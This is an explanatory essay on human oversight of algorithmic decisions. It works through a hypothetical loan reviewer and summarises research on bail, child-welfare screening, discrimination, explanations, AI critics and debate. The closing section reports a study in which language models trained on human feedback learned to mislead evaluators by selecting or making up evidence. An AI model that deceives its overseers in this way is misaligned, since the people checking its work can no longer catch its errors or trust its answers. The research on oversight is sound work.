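The system's average accuracy can also differ from its accuracy on the kind of output Tom checks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants would default. The system recommends refusing 100 people, of whom 75 would have defaulted and 25 would have repaid, and lending to the other 25 who will default. It has made 50 mistakes, so it is right 95 per cent of the time, but only 75 per cent of its refusals are right. If the bank sends Tom only the refusals, as banks usually would, and he is right on 80 per cent of those, he is the better judge of the files he sees and should follow his own view when he disagrees. His 80 per cent may also be an average, so he needs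 separate figures for his own accuracy and the system's on refusals.

Accuracy means even less when one answer is almost always right. If 95 of every 100 applicants would repay, a program that approved everybody would be right 95 per cent of the time without identifying a single applicant who would default.

Tom has more reason to be careful if the figure comes from the company that sold the system. It may have tested the system on another bank's customers or in another year, and it chose which results to publish. His deference was warranted because he had seen the bank's own tests. A sales brochure alone would have given him much weaker grounds for it.

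Even the bank's own tests can't show whether it was right to refuse someone a loan, because that person neither repays it nor defaults. The bank can check the system's predictions for past borrowers, but it has to assume that the people it turned down would have behaved like similar people who got loans. A reviewer of refusals therefore sees the files for which the bank has the least evidence. The bank could avoid this problem by counting an answer as right if it matches employees' past decisions, but then the system could score well by repeating their mistakes.

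Conditions can also change after the test. If a large local employer closes, the payment histories the system learned from become a poor guide to who will repay. Suppose the system's accuracy falls to 75 per cent while Tom, who has read about the closure, is still right 80 per cent of the time. They will now disagree on about 35 per cent of files instead of 23, and Tom will be right in 57 per cent of those disputes. He should now override the system when they disagree, but he can't observe that its accuracy has fallen. The rise in disagreements could alert him and the bank long before the first loans go bad. In 200 files, they would expect about 46 disagreements in normal times and about 70 after the change, which is too large a difference to put down to chance. The rise wouldn't prove that the system had become worse, since Tom might have, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

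These doubts count against the claim that a reviewer never has grounds to override the system, but they don't help Tom much. Learning that the system's 95 per cent is uncertain doesn't make his own judgement any better. He should prefer his own view only if the system's true accuracy on his files is below 80 per cent, and his own 80 per cent is probably an even rougher estimate, because banks have less occasion to test their employees than their software. Doubting the 95 per cent figure in general is therefore a reason to ask for better tests, but not yet a reason to overrule the system on a particular application.

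### What a disagreement is good for

The original argument gives Tom only two options on each file, to approve the output or override it. He could also find out more before deciding. He might phone the applicant, ask for a missing document or pass the file to a colleague who knows the applicant's line of business.

This makes his disagreements useful even though he is usually wrong when he disagrees. With independent errors, 40 of the system's 50 mistakes are among the 230 disputed files, so investigating 23 per cent of the files would give the bank a chance to correct 80 per cent of the mistakes. The system is right on only 83 per cent of the disputed files, so investigating them can be worthwhile even if the investigation is right less than 95 per cent of the time. If it reached the right answer on 90 per cent of them, the bank would make 17 more correct decisions per 1,000, and its overall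 accuracy would rise from 95 to almost 97 per cent.

Tom can contribute here without recognising a broken leg, just by forming his own view of each file and reporting when it differs from the system's. This takes a lot of work, though, with nearly six investigations for every mistake found. The method also fails if the applicant can't tell the bank anything new, since a second look at the same data by people like Tom would probably be no more accurate than the first.

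The method would work even less well if Tom and the system made the same mistakes. If Tom is also wrong on half of the files that the system gets wrong, the disputed files contain only 25 of its mistakes, and the system is right in 87.5 per cent of disputes. If he is wrong on all of them, investigating his disagreements finds none of its mistakes. Some overlap is likely when the system was trained on the decisions of employees like Tom, or when both work from the same incomplete file. When the file is incomplete, his agreement is also less reassuring than it seems, because he and the system lack the same information.

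The bank can reduce the overlap by asking Tom to record his own answer before he sees the recommendation, though this would use up much of the time the system was supposed to save.

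## What experiments show when people can overrule a better system

People who work with a system more accurate than they are usually decide better than they would without it, but worse than the system would alone. Some, however, gain nothing from the system, and a few outperform it because they have information it lacks. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published before 2025.

Comparing a person who has the system with the same person without it is easy to confuse with comparing the person and system together with the system alone. Suppose Tom, the loan reviewer who is right on 80 per cent of files, starts to see the recommendations of a system that is right on 95 per cent, and his own accuracy rises to 90 per cent. The bank could truthfully report that the system had halved Tom's mistakes, but also that Tom had doubled the system's mistakes, from 50 to 100 in every 1,000 files.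 Many published claims that "humans and AI work better together" rest only on the comparison with the unaided person, which doesn't show whether the review made decisions more accurate than the system's alone.

### Better than the person, worse than the system

The broadest evidence on both comparisons comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. They screened more than 5,000 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 separate results. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the usual spread of scores, so that results from different tasks, such as reading scans and spotting fake reviews, can be combined. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small,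 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever party was better alone. The results depended on which party was stronger, which matters a good deal for reviewers like Tom. When the AI was stronger, people with AI still beat unaided people by 0.74, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.71). When people were stronger, the combination beat both, by 0.46.

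One of the pooled experiments shows the split within a single design, with the same interface, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone but four points less accurate than the AI alone. With the birds, people and AI together did much better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task overall are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer who is weaker at the task would also be worse at judging when to overrule the AI. Tom had this problem in the earlier example, when he mistook ordinary loan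 files for unusual ones and made more mistakes than the system.

The finding is directly relevant to human review because in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. A bank would try to stay outside Article 22 in the same way. About 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when she confirms or refuses. These tasks showed a loss on average, while tasks such as writing text or making images showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

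Still, the 0.54 is an average over very different experiments, not a forecast for a particular bank. Nearly 98 per cent of the variation among the results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. Some studies also estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images, so chance could determine whether the human or the AI counted as the better one. Comparing the combination with whichever was lucky would make the loss look somewhat larger than it is.

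*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, describes two laboratory studies of criminal justice from 2019 that found a similar pattern. In one, participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. In the other, by Green and Chen, advice made people's predictions more accurate than those of a control group, but still much less accurate than the algorithm's.

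In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors in internal, family and emergency medicine a set of complex written cases. Half could use only their ordinary reference sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Expert raters scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were in. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of two points (plausible range minus four to plus eight). GPT-4 working alone had a median of 92 per cent.

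The doctors had a tool that scored far better than they did, but it barely helped them. They may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted that diagnosis. The trial did not test any of these explanations. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, by contrast, doctors seemed to follow a model's flawed recommendations too readily.

Neither trial tested review in the legal sense. The doctors in the 2024 trial worked out their own diagnoses and consulted a chatbot when they wished. If they had instead been given the chatbot's finished diagnoses to approve or reject, they might have approved most of them and scored much closer to 92 per cent. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the assumption that access to a better system makes a professional better, but weaker evidence against review.

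### When judges override a bail recommendation

Bail decisions come closer to Tom's job. In much of the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial. She often sees a computed risk score and a recommendation that she is free to reject.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied such judges in a large city on the US east coast. Their data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges received a report on each defendant with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which the defendant attended by video link and which generally lasted less than five minutes. They overrode about 12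 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

To measure whether these overrides helped, the economists had to separate skill from leniency. A judge who releases nearly everyone will see more defendants miss court than a strict colleague, even if she ranks them perfectly by risk. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagreed with the algorithm only about how many people to release would match it on this test.

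On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, about 15 per cent above the average rate. Ninety per cent of the judges underperformed the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than chance.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. *Man and machine* has a sample of only 62 judges, so that is about six people, but they are the best evidence that someone who reviews real cases can improve on a good algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges, at similar levels of risk and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court administrator could not have identified them from override rates. Age, politics and years on the bench did not distinguish them either, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

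The better judges seem to have differed from the others in their use of private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not the algorithm. The report might mention that a defendant was homeless, for example, or that a pretrial officer saw signs of mental illness. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions using only the data that the first one had. The better judges outperformed the algorithm that imitated them, so they must have been using other information that helped. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation, so whatever they were adding was mostly noise.

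The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warning signs that officers had noted. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This did not detectably improve their accuracy. In a survey, they placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did, and less on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

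These are the broken-leg cases in Meehl's argument, but most judges could not recognise them. The study is the strongest evidence against letting every reviewer override a better system at will. It doesn't show what the judges would have done without the algorithm. They clearly paid attention to it, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, and they may well have decided better with it than without it.

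### A recommendation that judges were right to resist

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, answers the question that the east coast study leaves open, but for a weaker tool, the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses nine factors, mostly about criminal history, to estimate the risk that someone will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets the person go without a deposit. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, officials had access to the assessment in half of the initial hearings and did not have to follow it.

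Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the share of judges' decisions that matched it from about 70 per cent to about 75 per cent, but did not change the share that turned out wrong. Judges set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the tool recommended it in more than a third.

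The tool alone did worse than the judges in that it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been arrested again if released on a signature. Whether it was worse overall depends on how bad one thinks an unnecessary demand for bail is compared with a release that leads to a new arrest. If it is at least 1.78 times as bad, the data favour the judges. At lower values the comparison is unclear, and the data did not favour the tool at any value the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

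Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an openly available language model, to decide the same cases from the same facts. It too was harsher than the judges, and it was less accurate. The researchers then looked for cases where showing judges the recommendation would help, and found them only where all the risk scores were high. Showing it only then would have prevented about one mistake per 100 cases.

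The judges in this trial relied on their own judgment and avoided the tool's excessive harshness, so the trial supports review. It doesn't support review of a better system, because the tool performed worse than the judges. It does show how hard it is to know in advance whether a system is better than the people reviewing it. A county that adopted the tool because statistical formulas usually outperform people, and ordered judges to follow it, would have jailed or charged more people for little benefit.

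The two bail studies may also disagree less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so a judge gained nothing from being more lenient than the algorithm's designers. In Dane County, the judges' decisions were compared with a recommendation that had its own cutoff built in, so some of the judges' advantage may have come from a better cutoff rather than better judgments of who was dangerous. A bank has the same problem when Tom approves loans that its system would refuse. He may be better than the system at spotting people who will repay, or he may just be willing to take more risk with the bank's money, and the bank should want to know which.

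A recommendation can also change decisions without adding information. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She thinks the judges may have felt safer being lenient because they could point to the algorithm if something went wrong.

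### Screeners who received faulty scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers catch mistakes comes from an accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help its child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool searched public records and scored each call from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

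The county later discovered that database errors had put zeros into some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. In effect, this was an accidental experiment in which workers were shown wrong scores without being told. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced.

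Workers noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator for nearly 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and for about 30 per cent of the others. Calls that should have carried the high-risk flag were about as likely to lead to an investigation when the displayed score was far too low as when it was right. The workers also seem to have been right by a measure independent of the tool. When investigators followed up calls in that middle range, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

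The workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls the tool flagged as high-risk and 57 per cent of those it flagged by mistake, a real but modest difference. Below the highest scores, overestimates had little effect on their decisions. The asymmetry is understandable, since wrongly dismissing a call may leave a child in danger, while wrongly investigating one means an unnecessary visit to a family.

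Ines, the employee who clicks "confirm" without opening files, would have caught none of these errors. The workers caught them because they had the caller's account and the county's records, which still held the correct information when the tool had filled in a zero. Most of them had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later, who had never decided without a score, would do as well. The researchers also note that the tool showed only a number, with no breakdown of its inputs. A breakdown might have exposed the zeros or persuaded workers that they needn't check the records.

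The workers probably did slightly better with the tool than without it. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones, and the share of investigations that ended with no help for the family fell from 63 to 56 per cent. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, something other than the tool could have contributed. The study can't show whether the workers improved on the tool when it was working correctly, because risk was only one of the things they were supposed to consider. A worker who decided against investigating a family that another investigator had just visited was not making an error, even if the score was 19.

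The hotline shows that people can stop a system's gross errors without being better than it at prediction. The equivalent error at a bank is refusing an applicant because of another customer's debts. Catching such errors is a good reason to keep somebody reading files, but a much weaker reason to let that person overrule the system's estimate when the applicant's data are correct. The east coast judges overruled estimates in this way, and most of them made the results worse.

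This suggests giving people a narrower job than approving every output. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task in advance between the person and the AI. Their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) note that designers often build algorithms to predict outcomes without modelling how the advice will affect people's decisions, so they formalise the design of recommendations for a person who still makes the decision. A bank that wanted to tailor its recommendations in this way would have to learn how its own reviewers respond to advice, which may differ between Tom and his colleague.

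### Do overseers correct discrimination?

People hope a reviewer will protect fairness as well as accuracy. A system trained on past decisions may have learned to prefer men or citizens, and EU policy relies on human oversight as one safeguard against this. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this safeguard with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* presented the work in January 2025.

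In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers report that participants followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases whether it was biased or not. Their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not bias based on nationality. The choice of system seems to have changed the outcome, and an employer makes that choice before any review begins.

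The participants rejected fair and unfair advice equally often, so their overrides did not filter out the discrimination. Ines did much the same when she approved every twentieth applicant to satisfy her manager. A follow rate of 55 per cent would still look healthy in an audit, and it would help an employer argue that its staff don't draw strongly on the system, which is the question in the SCHUFA ruling.

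The professionals should not take all the blame. A reviewer can rarely tell from a recommendation to reject one woman that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Seeing that pattern requires comparing many recommendations, which the employer can do but a reviewer with a single file usually cannot. Laws that require a person to consider each case therefore put the reviewer in the position where discrimination is hardest to detect.

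Outside the laboratory, overrides have worked both for and against disadvantaged groups. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk assessment tool, describes two cases from earlier research. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The reform widened the racial gap in release before trial and did not increase releases overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. In Virginia, following a sentencing tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges regularly departed from it and averted some of that harm.

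In Allegheny County, the tool did not noticeably widen racial gaps. Investigations of high-risk calls increased for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. In Dane County, the tool on its own was clearly less accurate than the judges for non-white defendants, and it recommended a lot of unnecessary cash bail for them. So by resisting the tool, the judges probably protected people it would have treated too harshly.

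A reviewer's discretion lets her own leanings into the decision, and the result depends on whether they happen to offset the system's or add to them. We therefore can't conclude from Kentucky that reviewers are prejudiced, or from Virginia that they are kind. The top tenth of the east coast judges beat the algorithm on both fairness and accuracy, while the weaker ones said they gave race more weight. An employer that wants fairer decisions needs to measure the outcomes of overrides for each group, because adding people with the power to disagree isn't enough on its own.

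### How far the results carry

The experiments differ from a bank's review in ways that could change the result. Many of those in the meta-analysis used students or paid online participants, who lose little if they misjudge a hotel review. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation of child abuse. Higher stakes could make a reviewer more careful, but they could also make her more defensive, so that she might follow the system even when she sees that it is wrong. The bail and child-welfare studies avoid this problem because they used real decisions. One found mostly harmful overrides and the other useful ones, so real stakes alone don't ensure that overrides help.

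Lack of practice could explain some of the poor results with language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports another randomised trial, in which 92 doctors worked through treatment decisions with or without GPT-4. Only 24 per cent of them used GPT weekly or more. Reviewers who work with a system every day might learn its weaknesses. But the east coast judges had received training on their risk scores and had used them for years, and AI training did not protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. Training is worth having, but there is little sign that it fixes the problem.

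The models have also changed since the meta-analysis, which stops in June 2023. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a follow-up to Goh's trial that tested whether a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration could help doctors more, and the Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, so even trials from 2025 used models that newer ones have since replaced. A stronger model is more likely to outperform the reviewer, and human overrides did the most damage when the AI was better. It also makes fewer of the crude errors that reviewers are good at catching. The bail tools were simple points systems, but the test with Llama 3 suggests that replacing them with a language model would not improve predictions much, since some outcomes are hard to predict.

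A model's high score when working alone can also overstate how much better it is, because the model may have seen the test cases during training. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases from a well-known medical journal, notes that this is possible for GPT-4 but unlikely to matter much, because the model still made frequent errors. A bank's files are private, so its own tests would not raise this doubt.

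The hardest problem is that nobody knows whether a defendant whom a judge detained would have come to court. Depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants, anywhere from none to 98 per cent of the east coast judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimated the share at 90 per cent, using the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random. A defendant whom a strict judge would have detained often came before a lenient one, who released him, and his behaviour helped the economists estimate what the strict judge's detainees would have done. The estimate depends on that reasoning and on the assumption that the judges were trying only to prevent missed hearings and new arrests, as the law required.

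The Dane County trial got around the problem differently, and a bank could copy its method. Suppose the bank shows Tom the system's recommendation on a random 1,000 files and hides it on another 1,000. Without the recommendation he lends to 800 people, of whom 740 repay and 60 default. With it he again lends to 800, but 750 repay and 50 default. The recommendation has clearly prevented ten bad loans. It has also prevented about ten wrong refusals, although nobody can observe a wrong refusal. Because the bank divided the files at random, each batch contains about the same number of people who would repay, so if Tom lent to ten more of them in one batch, he must have refused about ten fewer. The bank learns that the recommendation prevents about 20 mistakes per 1,000 files without finding out how many mistakes Tom makes.

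This works only for comparing Tom with the system to Tom without it. To find out whether it would do better without Tom, the bank would need to know whether the people he refused and the system would have approved would have repaid, but they never got a loan. Ben-Michael and colleagues could give only a range for that comparison. The range was narrow enough to show that the tool demanded cash bail too often, but according to the earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), the analysis covers only around 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial. A bank could get a firmer answer by lending to a small random sample of the applicants on whom Tom and the system disagree, and accepting the losses.

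## Whether explanations and AI assistance help reviewers find errors

Explaining a system's output to a reviewer can make his decisions more accurate, but experiments suggest that this is mainly because he accepts more outputs, whether right or wrong. Having a second AI argue against the output has worked better in some experiments, most clearly when the reviewer could rely on the evidence it cited. This might help Tom, the loan reviewer who is less accurate than his bank's system, notice another customer's debts in an applicant's file. It would probably help him much less to judge whether the system had overestimated an applicant's risk of default.

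### Appropriate reliance

Researchers call the goal of such help appropriate reliance, meaning that a person accepts the system's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance, points out that someone who always follows an accurate system may get good results through compliance alone, without relying on it appropriately.

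Agreement rates therefore don't show whether reviewers rely on the system appropriately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right in exactly 75 per cent of cases. Some participants saw only the advice. Others also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a written explanation of each conclusion. The table gives each outcome as a share of all decisions, first for the advice alone and then for the fullest help.

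| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 50.8% → 58.0% | 14.1% → 16.1% |
| Participant overrode it | 24.2% → 17.0% | 10.9% → 8.9% |

With the fullest help, participants agreed with the AI in 74 per cent of cases instead of 65, and the share of correct decisions (top left plus bottom right) rose from 62 to 67 per cent. They overrode 35 per cent of the wrong advice, down from 44 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. The increases in agreement and correct decisions don't prove that the help worked, though a bank might read them that way, because someone who accepted all the advice would have agreed with the AI every time and been right in 75 per cent of cases without catching a single error.

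A better measure is the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. With the advice alone, participants accepted 68 per cent of the right advice and 56 per cent of the wrong, a gap of about 12 points. With the fullest help, they accepted 77 and 65 per cent, a gap of about 13 points, so they were more trusting but hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong.

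### Explaining the output

An explanation is supposed to help the reviewer judge the grounds for the system's output. When the system recommends a refusal, the software shows the reviewer what counted most, either by highlighting parts of the file or by writing a short justification, and he considers whether these grounds make sense. If wrong outputs usually come with bad grounds, he will notice more of the errors.

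The best-known test of this idea is by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They had noticed that the AI was more accurate than the people it was helping in all eight earlier studies that seemed to show explanations improving people's decisions. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their decisions.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the reviews or a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions.

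On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89 per cent of the time, and with highlighted words added, the figure was 88 per cent. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

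The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on that task without help, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to distrust the AI. This result offers little reassurance about weaker reviewers, who need help with the mistakes they can't see unaided.

The researchers also tested a design that highlighted the best evidence for both the AI's answer and the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. Participants followed the uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One likely reason is that a person who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer. If Tom became suspicious of every refusal on which the system was unsure, he would still have to choose between the system's estimate and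 his own, which is usually worse.

Participants often liked the explanations more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the cautious design with human-written highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but they were no more accurate. A bank therefore learns little about error detection by asking its reviewers whether they find the explanations helpful.

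Newer models write far more fluent explanations, but the used-car experiment suggests that the problem remains. GPT-5.1's explanations raised the share of right advice that people accepted from 70 to 75 per cent, without a detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice. Separating the assessments of the photographs and the specifications also led people to accept more right advice, but it reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 42 to 36 per cent.

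The extra trust came from cases where the two assessments agreed. The researchers had arranged the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right, and participants had no way of knowing this. Outside the experiment, two assessments based on different evidence probably do agree more often when they are right, so the participants' trust was not foolish. It is more worrying that participants seemed to take no notice when the assessments contradicted each other.

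*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Explanations and confidence figures tell people about the system and how reliable it is, while other designs push people to consider the evidence themselves. Cognitive forcing, a design of the second kind, makes people do some work before accepting the advice. According to Mishra and colleagues, it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. They also cite research finding that whether a person can independently verify a claim predicts reliance better than whether an explanation is present.

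Some parts of a loan decision are easy to verify. If the explanation gives "three missed payments on a credit card" as the main reason, Tom can look for the card in the applicant's records, and if she has never had one, he has found an error. If the explanation is that people with her income and debts often default, he can check her income and debts but not the conclusion drawn from them.

### A second AI that looks for faults

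A system's own explanations usually support its recommendation. A bank could instead use a second AI model, a critic, to check each output and flag possible mistakes for Tom. He would then only have to decide whether each objection is sound, instead of searching a long file for the error himself.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises earlier experiments, which found that critiques written by a model help people notice flaws in model-written summaries and code. However, the critiques also describe problems that don't exist.

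False objections matter a great deal when the system is accurate. Suppose it decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. The critic objects to 30 of those 50 and to 76 of the 950 right ones. Tom receives 106 objections, of which 28 per cent are justified. If he accepts them all, he corrects 30 decisions but makes 76 right ones wrong, and accuracy falls from 95 to 90.4 per cent.

The critic becomes valuable if the reviewer can judge its objections. If he accepts 24 of the 30 good objections and 8 of the 76 bad ones, the bank makes 966 correct decisions, 16 more than the system alone. With those 24 accepted, the bank is better off as long as he rejects more than about two-thirds of the bad ones. Whether he can do this depends on whether the objections point to something he can check. He can settle "the applicant repaid this loan in May, see her bank statement" in a minute, but "her income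 may not be stable" gives him nothing to look up.

Mishra and colleagues describe research in which participants saw one AI's advice alongside a second opinion from another AI. When the two disagreed, participants relied less on the first AI, whether or not it was right. A critic that made Tom doubt good and bad outputs equally would only move him from over-reliance to under-reliance.

### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

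A critic can mislead Tom if nobody answers it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI models argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims over several rounds. A person then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The method relies on the assumption that defending a falsehood against a capable opponent is harder than defending the truth.

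*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The two debaters could read the story but the human judges could not, so the judges knew less than the models they were judging. Each debater had three turns of up to 150 words. A tool checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, and the judges knew which had passed.

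Judges who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60 per cent of the time. After questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers, they were right 78 per cent of the time. After reading a debate, they were right 88 per cent of the time. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, and the judges didn't know which cases these were.

In a separate test where another language model acted as judge, making a single adviser more persuasive made the judge less accurate, but making both debaters more persuasive made it more accurate. The advantage of the debater defending the correct answer grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

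In these experiments, the debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the story. Quotations were checked, so a debater with a false answer could not make up passages without being caught. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, it could have invented a story in which its answer was true. A bank can similarly verify a quoted line in a dispute about whether a payment appears in an applicant's bank statement, but there is no passage to quote in a dispute about whether she will lose her job next year.

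Later experiments used questions closer to those on which people have their own opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. The researchers made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic.

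After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose the true statement 57.6 per cent of the time, up from 41.3 per cent before. A single adviser made no significant difference. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent, and even after the debate the judges were wrong more than two times in five. Combining the votes of several judges, giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing.

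Judges' confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence after the debate were correct 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total. A bank could similarly let Tom settle the files he is sure about and send the others for further investigation.

None of these accuracy figures would justify letting a judge overrule a system that is right 95 per cent of the time. Debate gives both answers an equally able advocate, so it hides which answer the accurate system would have given if asked directly. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a language model that could read the whole story while judging was right about 92.5 per cent of the time, more often than the human judges were after a debate. Debate is most useful when there is some reason not to simply accept the system's own answer. For Tom, that might mean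 holding a debate only on the files where he already disagrees with the system.

The gain may also shrink as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### When a fluent argument is wrong

All the help described here is text that an AI model writes to influence a reviewer. Clear writing helps Tom follow a correct explanation, but it can also make a wrong one convincing. Ruth confirmed a refusal after reading an employer's letter that contradicted it. She might have hesitated if the system had given no reasons, and a smooth explanation of why the recorded salary was the relevant figure could have removed her last doubt.

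Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train language models, may make this worse. People rate a model's answers, and the training adjusts the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, the training rewards both.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training models on human feedback can make their errors harder for people to catch. They gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a computer program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work more often, but its correctness barely improved. In one setup, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. The model had learned to pick favourable evidence or make it up.

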